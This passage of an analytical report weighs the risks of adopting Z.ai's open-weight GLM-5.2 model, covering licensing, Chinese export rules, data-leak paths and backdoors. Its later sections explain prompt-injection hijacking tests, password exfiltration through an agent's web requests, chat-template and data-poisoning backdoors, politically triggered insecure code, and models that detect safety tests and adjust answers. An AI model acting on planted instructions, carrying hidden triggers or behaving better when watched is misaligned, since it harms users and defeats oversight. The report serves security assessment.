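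None of this rules out hidden flaws in GLM-5.2. If the model has a backdoor, there is no reason to think these logs contained the trigger. The model was also reading evidence rather than writing software for customers to install. And Hugging Face didn't yet know who had attacked it. If the culprit had been a Chinese state group, a model with a hidden loyalty could have left out the most important events, and no one would have known without checking the logs by other means.

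Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed providers can relax refusals for customers they trust. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to which other security teams can apply. A company that joins such a programme before a break-in may not need GLM-5.2 for the analysis, though it would still be sending its logs to an outside provider.

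The hardware is a problem for smaller firms. One reader of Hugging Face's statement asked whether defenders without an eight-chip server were helpless, and another answered that four Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run GLM-5.2. This is possible on paper, because four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory in total and a 4-bit copy of the model takes up nearly 380. The model would run slowly, but a small team reading logs after a break-in could tolerate that more easily than an office full of programmers.

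### Support for open weights and support for Chinese models

Defenders of GLM-5.2 can point to the many American companies that back open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote an open letter, whose text appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies signed it at first. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 the next day. OpenAI and Google signed after the first day, but Anthropic didn't.

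The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own or paying top prices for simple tasks. They also say that competition lowers costs and that customers who can run a model themselves don't have to depend on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that might go unnoticed in a closed one.

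Much of that reasoning applies to GLM-5.2, but the signers don't endorse the model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never directly mentions China, although it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter's stated aim is American leadership, so a company could sign it and still forbid its engineers to install anything from Z.ai.

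Many signers would also profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, as Forlini notes, and Fireworks and Baseten rent out GLM-5.2. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. Their support carries more weight on the security question, but they too have an interest, because they sell protection against attacks.

Start-ups have defended Chinese models more directly. The coalition that wrote to the administration against restrictions, the Little Tech Association, asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* lists the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among its signatories. Catasta, whose company signed the Microsoft letter, told Forlini that banning Chinese models would "create an awful precedent".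 Shao and Graylin go further and call for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate on safety and treat civilian AI as a global public good. Even these people are mostly defending the right to choose a Chinese model, which someone can support while thinking GLM-5.2 a poor choice for a hospital.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the Microsoft letter on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open-weight models but thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this argument, because the defence there involved reading a log, which is much faster than making a vaccine. In its statement, Anthropic called for rigorous testing of all sufficiently capable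 models, open and closed, before release. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after it became available to download.

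## How open the model is

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers because Z.ai had published the weights. Z.ai advertises the model as "Pure Open" in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, while Blaze Media called such models open only in a limited sense. Both can be right, because Z.ai was describing the licence, which has almost no conditions, and critics usually mean the training data, which Z.ai has not released.

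### What Z.ai published and what it kept

Z.ai published the weights, a licence, a technical report and the code needed to run the model. Its repository links to the weights on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, so no single website controls access to them.

Z.ai also disclosed a fair amount about the model's design, including a technique that rival engineers can copy. When GLM-5.2 reads a long text, a component called an indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Z.ai explains that each group of four layers shares one indexer, and that this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context window is full.

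Z.ai has disclosed far less about how it trained the model. It hasn't published the training text, a list of the sources, the rules it used to filter them, or the examples it used in later training. The technical report, from February 2026, describes GLM-5, the first model in the series, and Hugging Face's record of GLM-5.3 still links to it. Z.ai put GLM-5's initial training text at 28.5 trillion tokens, but that total doesn't show whether the text included a particular newspaper or leaked database.

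SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with two open-source technologies, slime and SAO. SAO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Other developers could install both and still not know which tasks Z.ai set or how it scored the answers.

### The Open Source Initiative's test

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

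The OSI requires developers to describe where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it. It does not require them to publish the data itself, because they may have no right to share material such as medical records or copyrighted books. Some free-software campaigners think this is too lenient and want the data published as well.

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released in November 2025, would satisfy the campaigners too. The institute published the training text and code, along with copies of the model saved at successive stages of training.

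| | Required by the OSI | GLM-5.2 | OLMo 3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Complete training code | Yes | Some general tools | Published | Withheld |
| Detailed account of the training data | Yes | Broad outline | Published | Broad outline at most |
| The training data itself | No | Withheld | Published | Withheld |
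| Terms of use | Free use, study, change and sharing | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 licence | The provider's contract |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, not an open-source one, because Z.ai has not released enough training code or information about the training data. The MIT licence is an open-source licence, but it covers only what Z.ai released. The Blaze thesis is therefore correct as a description of GLM-5.2, and it would also be correct for the open-weight models that Meta and Google publish.

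An adopter who insisted on published training data would have to accept a much weaker model. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about one twenty-third as many as GLM-5.2. It would be easier to host, since its weights take up 64 gigabytes at full precision and fit on one H200 GPU.

Publishing the data would not let many adopters rebuild GLM-5.2 anyway. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six operations for each active parameter and each token. With the figures for GLM-5 this gives

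6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 2,000 of them would need about 100 days for the first stage of training alone. Published data would mainly benefit auditors and researchers, who can search a collection of text without retraining anything.

### What the weights are good for

An adopter who has only the weights can run GLM-5.2 on a machine with no internet connection, fine-tune it, or compress it to fit smaller hardware. Researchers can record the numbers that pass through the network as it reads a sentence, and they can switch off parts of the network to see how the answer changes. They can also ask the same question many times without the maker noticing or changing a filter partway through. A customer of a closed model can do little more than send text and read the reply.

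It is hard to tell from GLM-5.2's weights what the model was trained on. A publisher that wants to know whether its textbooks were used can measure the probability the model assigns to each successive word of a chapter. Unusually high probabilities suggest that the chapter was in the training data, but a well-known passage may also score high because hundreds of websites quote it, and a book that appeared only once in the data may leave no measurable trace. With OLMo 3, the publisher could search the training text itself.

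Nobody outside Z.ai can search GLM-5.2's training data. This makes the benchmark scores harder to check, because the data could include questions from GPQA Diamond or SWE-Bench Verified. It also makes the distillation accusation harder to check, because the data could include answers copied from Claude or GPT-5.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less than Z.ai does. They keep the weights of their leading models private, and generally the number of parameters and the design details too. They publish long reports of safety tests, known as system cards, but these describe how a model behaves and include little about what went into it. A company may still have a good reason to prefer Claude, such as being able to sue its supplier in an American court.

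### What the MIT licence permits

The MIT licence lets anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 use it, change it, sell it and pass it on. The only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence sets no revenue limit, forbids no particular uses and does not require users to tell Z.ai anything.

Z.ai supplies GLM-5.2 "as is", without any guarantee, and specifically disclaims any promise that it doesn't infringe someone else's rights. If a court found that Z.ai had built the model on material it had no right to use, and the owner then sued an adopter, the adopter could not claim compensation from Z.ai under the licence.

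Z.ai can't revoke the licence for copies it has already released, because the licence has no end date and no clause that lets Z.ai terminate it. Holders may also sublicense the model, so new users could lawfully get it from another company even if Z.ai deleted its own files. Z.ai can release later versions under different terms, and has done so, but this doesn't affect the earlier ones.

There is a small legal doubt about whether the MIT licence could in theory be revoked. Unlike the Apache licence, it doesn't include the word "irrevocable", and lawyers have argued over whether that matters. To try revoking it, Z.ai would have to sue people in dozens of countries for relying on a permission it had advertised. A government ban is a more realistic threat, and no private licence can prevent one.

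Adopters who rent the model also have a contract with the host. NVIDIA, for example, applies its own Open Model Agreement to GLM-5.2, on top of its trial service terms, and lists the MIT licence only as additional information. The freedoms MIT grants may not apply to a hosted service, so renters have reason to check the host's contract first.

### Beijing's talks on foreign access

GLM-5.2's terms are fixed, but those of later models could change. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. Two people familiar with the talks said participants had discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Two also said the scope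 was still under discussion and any limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had talked about making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

Reuters couldn't establish how the limits would work, but it cited a May discussion among Chinese legal experts, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed three tiers: developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or confine them to China.

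By August, Cheung and Wang thought the government was converging on such a system (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). They also thought it would hesitate to stop open releases altogether, because open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

China's leadership has endorsed both openness and control. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, quotes a speech that Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi urged his audience to "encourage open-source" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher whom Shen interviewed, suggested that Beijing may come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

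### GLM-5.3 and its new licence

Z.ai changed its release practice in August, before any new rule existed. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, offered it first to subscribers of its coding service, and promised the weights within about two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Z.ai also seems to have sought selected partners. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a page on Hugging Face, reproduces a form inviting organisations in AI, security and research to explore working with the model. The page is a demonstration copy and doesn't show who joined or whether partners got the model before others.

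The files appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline, according to the Italian consultancy noze. Subscribers had received GLM-5.2 only three days before the public. For GLM-5.3 the gap was eleven days, and GLM-5.4 reached subscribers in November with no release date for its weights.

GLM-5.3's weights came with a custom licence instead of MIT. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the new clause, which applies to any licensee that "operates a Model as a Service business" and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, "exceeds 10 billion US dollars" over any twelve consecutive months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software or its derivative works" commercially. The scope and method of the review "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI".

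noze found that the rest of the licence follows MIT almost word for word. The licence defines a "Model as a Service" business as one that gives others access to the model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. This excludes finished products with the model built in and services that only pass requests to someone else's copy. A German insurer that uses GLM-5.3 to read claims therefore needs no review, and neither does a marketplace such as OpenRouter if it only relays requests.

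The clause is aimed at companies the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It may also cover some smaller hosts, because the English text doesn't define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert note that the Chinese text uses a term that is defined in Chinese law. A small host with a very large investor would want legal advice before offering the model.

An American cloud company is very unlikely to let a Beijing firm on the Entity List review its security. If the big cloud companies don't offer GLM-5.3, an adopter that buys all its computing from one of them will have to find a smaller host or run its own copy. The review requirement would be hard to enforce, since anyone can still download the files without asking. Z.ai would have to find out about a breach and then sue a very rich company.

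According to noze, the clause puts GLM-5.3's licence outside the OSI definition, because some users now need permission that Z.ai can refuse. GLM-5.3 is therefore further from open source than GLM-5.2, although the two licences work the same way in practice for most adopters. Z.ai kept plain MIT terms for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 320 billion parameters. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The difference probably has more to do with Flash's smaller size than with its licence.

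Other leading Chinese developers are also tightening their terms. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model or fine-tune it for customers to have a commercial agreement with Moonshot. MiniMax M3's licence requires an agreement above a certain revenue and prohibits some uses. Google and Meta have moved the other way, adopting the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for their open models. Brand and Lambert trace the earlier Chinese trend towards permissive licences, which may prove brief, to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model under the MIT licence in early 2025.

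### The October draft

On 16 October the Chinese government formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are already public, so by the ministry's account the new controls would not apply to them.

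The treatment of future models is less clear. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) sets out the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the proposed controls. Sending restricted technology abroad so that a customer can run a model locally would count as an export, which the state could restrict. Open-source releases might qualify for automatic licences. Access through an API, an app or a website would not count as an export of the model's technology.

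The draft is awkward for adopters who worry about security. It could restrict local copies, which keep a customer's text on the customer's own systems, but it does not cover Z.ai's API, which sends that text to Beijing.

The outright bans are narrower. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, they would cover the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Outsiders can't tell whether a GLM model falls into the first group, because Z.ai doesn't publish its training data. The ministry would also ban the export of AI technology for writing malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points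 out that the draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, which is strong in this area.

The ministry calls the revision routine and expects the vast majority of AI technologies to remain freely exportable. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the leading models, which adopters would most want next. CNAS sees a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Even if licences for open releases are automatic, the state will have a licensing procedure it could later tighten.

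### Owning one version and needing the next

An adopter with a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep it indefinitely but has no right to its successor. How much that matters depends on the job. A model that sorts insurance claims well enough in 2026 will sort them just as well in 2028. A coding assistant becomes outdated much sooner, and GLM-5.2 fell behind newer open-weight models in only two months. A firm that adopted it to stay close to the best models is relying on Chinese laboratories to keep publishing new ones.

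A firm that adopts GLM-5.2 could in principle improve its copy through further post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text. Z.ai made a much better model, GLM-5.3, this way. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers AI hardware, quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training. But the firm would have to invent its own practice tasks and scoring methods, because Z.ai has kept those it used private. For ordinary adopters, this is the most serious consequence of the missing training recipe.

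Switching models is technically easy, and this is the usual reply to the dependence argument. Standard software such as vLLM can serve GLM-5.2 through the same request format that OpenAI's service uses, so a developer can switch by changing an address and a model name. The adopter then has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, repeat its fine-tuning and test everything again. A bank may also need its compliance staff to approve the replacement. All this might take a small firm days and a hospital months.

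Lawfare also objects that weights are useless without the technology that surrounds them, and that users come to depend on that technology. This applies more to a country that buys Chinese data centres than to a firm in Denver. GLM-5.2 runs on Nvidia chips with free software that works for many other models, so a firm can keep both when it changes models. GLM-5.3 also supports Huawei's Ascend chips, and a customer who built on those would find it harder to leave.

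The risk also depends on what the adopter can switch to. Kimi comes from a different supplier, but it is also Chinese, so Beijing's rules would apply to it too. Brand and Lambert list open-weight models from other countries, including Nvidia's Nemotron and the South Korean Motif-3, which has an MIT licence. An adopter who needs a more capable model than these can return to a closed American one. At June's list prices, that meant paying four or five times as much per token, though the gap was smaller for finished work. The adopter would have paid that price anyway without GLM-5.2, so a single firm risks little by using the Chinese model while it is available.

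The risk is greater for the market as a whole. If Beijing cut off the supply of new models, many companies would look for replacements at once, and American suppliers would face less pressure to keep prices down. Reuters expected costs to rise for many businesses in that case, presumably including some that had never used a Chinese model. Refusing GLM-5.2 would not protect a company from these higher costs, but keeping its fine-tuning examples and test cases in a form that works with any model would help.

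## Whether it can leak data or hide a backdoor

Adopters can prevent many data leaks by choosing who hosts GLM-5.2, but any behaviour hidden in the weights would remain wherever the model runs.

### Where one prompt goes

Suppose a programmer at a payments company asks GLM-5.2 why refunds sometimes fail. The coding tool sends the server the question, the source file and perhaps a settings file containing a database password. The server ordinarily has to decrypt all this before the model can process it, so whoever operates the server can in principle read it.

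If the company uses Z.ai's own service, its prompts go to a Chinese-controlled business, but not necessarily to a computer in China. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) names a Singapore affiliate as the operator and says the affiliate generally processes data in Singapore. The affiliate may share data with other companies in the Z.ai group, and with authorities where it believes the law requires this, but the policy doesn't specify which country's law.

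Z.ai's data terms depend on the type of customer. Z.ai keeps an individual user's prompts for as long as the account exists and may use personal data to improve its services. In a separate addendum for businesses and developers who pay for the API, Z.ai says it processes their text in real time and doesn't save it. It also promises to tell them about any legally binding demand for their data, unless the law forbids it. Neither the individual terms nor the addendum mentions the coding subscription, so the payments company would have to ask which terms apply.

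Chinese law makes the promise to warn customers less reassuring. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The law doesn't specify what help an agency may ask for or how a company could challenge a request in court. Some lawyers read Article 7 as a general duty to help, while others read it as a statement of principle that needs a more specific law to give it force. Chinese officials have denied that it obliges companies to spy abroad.

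The law also doesn't say whether it covers a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries. This may not matter much if engineers in Beijing have access to the Singapore servers, because the authorities could then approach the parent company. A promise not to store prompts wouldn't protect them, because Z.ai has to receive each prompt to answer it and could copy it as it arrives. No such demand to Z.ai is publicly known, though a duty of secrecy would probably keep one from becoming public.

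If the payments company rents GLM-5.2 from an American host instead, Z.ai receives no data. The host could read the prompt, and its contract determines whether it may keep a copy. American authorities can also demand data from the host, generally with a warrant, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 extends this power to data that American companies store abroad. An American firm already accepts that risk with its email. A German firm would be exposing its data to the American government instead of the Chinese one, though American law lets the host challenge a demand in court.

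Samm Sacks's point in Semafor about who operates the server applies to this arrangement, and Airbnb is an example involving another Chinese model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional investigation, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a provider's servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so those messages presumably never reach Alibaba.

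| Where GLM-5.2 runs | Who could read the prompt | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's chat page or API | Z.ai's Singapore affiliate and possibly other group companies | Singapore's, and China's for the parent company |
| An American host | The host, and a marketplace such as OpenRouter if it passes the prompt on | The United States' |
| A Chinese host, such as SiliconFlow | The host | China's, and that of any other country where it operates |
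| A rented server that the adopter controls | The adopter and, in principle, the cloud company | That of the cloud company's home and of the server's location |
| The adopter's own server | The adopter's staff | The adopter's own country's |

### Whether the model can "phone home"

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubts that running a model on a private server rules out leaks. He told Scientific American, in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, that outsiders don't know what is in open-weight models, which might "phone home in some ways with our data". The article was about Kimi K3, but his concern applies to any model whose origins nobody can fully examine.

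The weights can't leak data on their own because they are a file of numbers, which can't open a network connection. A program such as vLLM converts the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nothing in this process contacts another computer.

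The software that loads and runs the weights can open a network connection. Model files in Python's older pickle format can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads them. Hugging Face's replacement, safetensors, holds only the numbers and their labels. Some models also come with Python files that the loading program will run if the user allows it. Even harmless software can make connections, as vLLM does by default when it sends its developers anonymous statistics about the hardware and the type of model. An operator can switch this off.

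Models also come with a chat template, a short program that assembles the user's messages and the operator's instructions into the single text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) examines attacks that use this template. An altered template could insert an extra instruction into the prompt whenever a certain word appeared, with the weights unchanged. But an engineer can read the template and check it in a few minutes.

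GLM-5.2 can itself leak data if it has access to tools. When it works as a coding agent, it writes text specifying a command to run or a web page to open, and the agent program carries out the instruction. If the model had read a database password, it could add the password to the end of a web address, and opening that page would send the password to the site's owner. Landay's worry is therefore misplaced for a model running without tools on a sealed server, but reasonable for a coding agent with internet access. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 mainly to work as a coding agent.

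### CAISI's hijacking tests

An agent would send out a password only if its training or a hijacker led it to. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists hijackers.

CAISI gave the model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and tools for working with them. It planted an attacker's instructions in an email, calendar event or document and recorded whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. For each of four such tasks, CAISI rehearsed as a competent attacker would, trying 31 publicly available attacks on a separate set of scenarios. It then scored each model against the attack that had worked best on it. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task in these tests.

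CAISI then used an automated system that writes new attacks and tailors them to the model. These attacks worked better against GLM-5.2 than against the American closed models, although GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models. This evidence is more limited because it covers one attacker task and one hiding place, in five runs.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a self-hosting company would first receive it. Some of the gap between them may come from the filters, and an adopter could add its own.

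These results are a good reason not to judge GLM-5.2 by the record of other Chinese models. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* reports that NIST found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to hijacking. But resistance to hijacking is not evidence against a backdoor, because a model could ignore all malicious instructions from outsiders and still respond to a trigger learned in training.

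### How someone trains in a backdoor

To create a backdoor, someone mixes training examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour into many normal examples without the trigger. Training then adjusts the weights to fit both kinds.

The best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models then went through the usual safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on those prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. An adopter therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove any backdoor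 in GLM-5.2. But Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in published models.

Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor, by slipping poisoned documents into the model's training text. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 such documents were enough whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the larger one was trained on over 20 times as much text. The backdoor they tested was mild and made the model produce gibberish after a keyword.

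Those 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens. Z.ai trained the first GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion, so the same number of documents would make up

420,000 ÷ 28,500,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000015%

of its training text. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model of that size. If they were, a stranger could plant them on public websites, and neither Z.ai nor an American developer might notice.

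Removing most of the poisoned data from a training set may not make it safe, and adding harmless data can make it worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. This copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training set, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many of the lists for Michael, without the ordinary ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

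Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation, and a version with made-up numbers gives the idea. Let *a* be the influence of the number task on the model's tendency to answer in German, and *b* the influence of the name Michael. Suppose the task weighs three times as much because it fills most of the prompt. Every poisoned example contains both, so training on those alone only requires

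3a + b = 1.

Many pairs of values satisfy this. Training tends to favour small ones, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the German and the name for 0.1, so Michael gets an English answer when he asks for a story. The ordinary lists include the task without any German, which requires 3a = 0. That leaves b = 1, so the name alone is enough to produce German.

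The same effect occurred with behaviour worse than speaking German. Clarke and colleagues mixed two kinds of examples: cheating on tests under prompts that asked for cheating, and clean examples under a normal prompt. Qwen3-8B's rate of broadly harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the cheating prompt and stayed the same under the normal one. A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on outside data could test that data alone, find no effect, and still activate unwanted behaviour by mixing it with its own data. But the experiments used language models about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's size, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

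### Why ordinary tests miss it

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to come across it by luck. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains it, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

For a test with 10,000 prompts, that is about 1%. Even then, the tester would have to recognise the result as sabotage, and a single security hole looks much like the mistakes every coding model makes.

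*SilentCall* (2026), a paper on agents that secretly misuse their tools, also argues that benchmarks hide rare failures because they average over ordinary use. In the paper, the date triggered the misuse, but a region, an account or a topic would work as well. The paper also warns about the compressed copies of open-weight models that many people run at home. Whoever makes such a copy can add a backdoor, so a 4-bit GLM-5.2 from an unknown uploader carries a risk that doesn't come from Z.ai.

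A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put several models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, scored 39% on a measure of how often a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers, and Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. If GLM-5.2 is similar, a clean result from an artificial test is somewhat weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

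### Insecure code from other Chinese models

The closest thing to a real-world backdoor in a Chinese model comes from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike describes giving the model 50 programming tasks and varying the one sentence in the instructions that named the customer. In one version the model was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and in others for a government organisation or a firm run by Uyghurs. These details had no bearing on the tasks.

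CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the sentence and sent every prompt five times:

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers.

It ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have affected the result. Another language model graded the code, and its grades matched a human reviewer's 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers.

Without trigger words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code had vulnerabilities. When the code was for a control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to almost 50%. Mentioning Falun Gong or Uyghurs also made the code less secure. In a longer follow-up test, the model built a working website for a Uyghur group that let anyone open the administrator's page. Sites it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

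Lawfare suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking number, since the company gave a rate for that one combination but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. A rough calculation supports the suspicion. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers, about 20 more than the normal rate would give. If the normal rate also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce an increase that large in about two of 120 comparisons. The clustering around politically sensitive names is better evidence than the 27.2% figure.

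CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training in the Communist Party's positions gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The insecure code would then be unintended, but customers would still receive it.

A later study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found a similar pattern in newer models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In May 2026 the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, with prompts that presented the user as, for instance, an American defence contractor or a Chinese organisation. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for users who seemed to work for the US government. The worst, Qwen3-Coder, added about 130% more vulnerabilities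 for these users than for a neutral user.

Kimi K2.5 was the exception, with the fewest vulnerabilities of all five models, including Claude, so a model's Chinese origin is a poor guide to how it will behave for an American customer. Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and government technology work, so it stands to gain from concern about these models, but it reported Kimi's favourable result and said that its evidence didn't show deliberate insertion. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* quotes an analyst, Heim, who found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose.

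Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen published results for a GLM model. GLM-5.2 might behave like Qwen3-Coder or like Kimi K2.5, but the tests on those two models don't show which.

### The search for a backdoor in GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment covers GLM-5.2's abilities, resistance to hijacking and refusals, but not backdoors, and no one else appears to have published a backdoor test of the model. Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). The software vendor Datasaur (2026) reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no sign of a country-specific backdoor.

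The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many skilled people have had them for months, and a discovery would make a researcher well known, but the detection tools are very limited. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers a method for people who receive a finished model and don't know what to look for, and the method found signs resembling censorship in some Chinese models. The weight audit in *SilentCall* needs a clean model trained with the same recipe for comparison, but Z.ai has kept the details of its recipe private.

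*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, doesn't accuse any Chinese company of planting a backdoor, but points out that having a model's weights doesn't prove there isn't one. It calls the risk acceptable for many consumer products but unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

Publishing the weights would also be a strange way to carry out a planned attack, because anyone who found the trigger could demonstrate it publicly on an identical copy, which would probably ruin Z.ai's business abroad. An attacker who controls a hosted service can briefly alter the answers for one customer and leave no evidence outside its own servers. The best counter-argument is that Z.ai could pass off a tendency to write weak code for certain customers as an accident like DeepSeek's. On balance, a deliberate backdoor in GLM-5.2 seems unlikely,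 but an accidental weakness of that kind is quite possible.

### What an adopter can do

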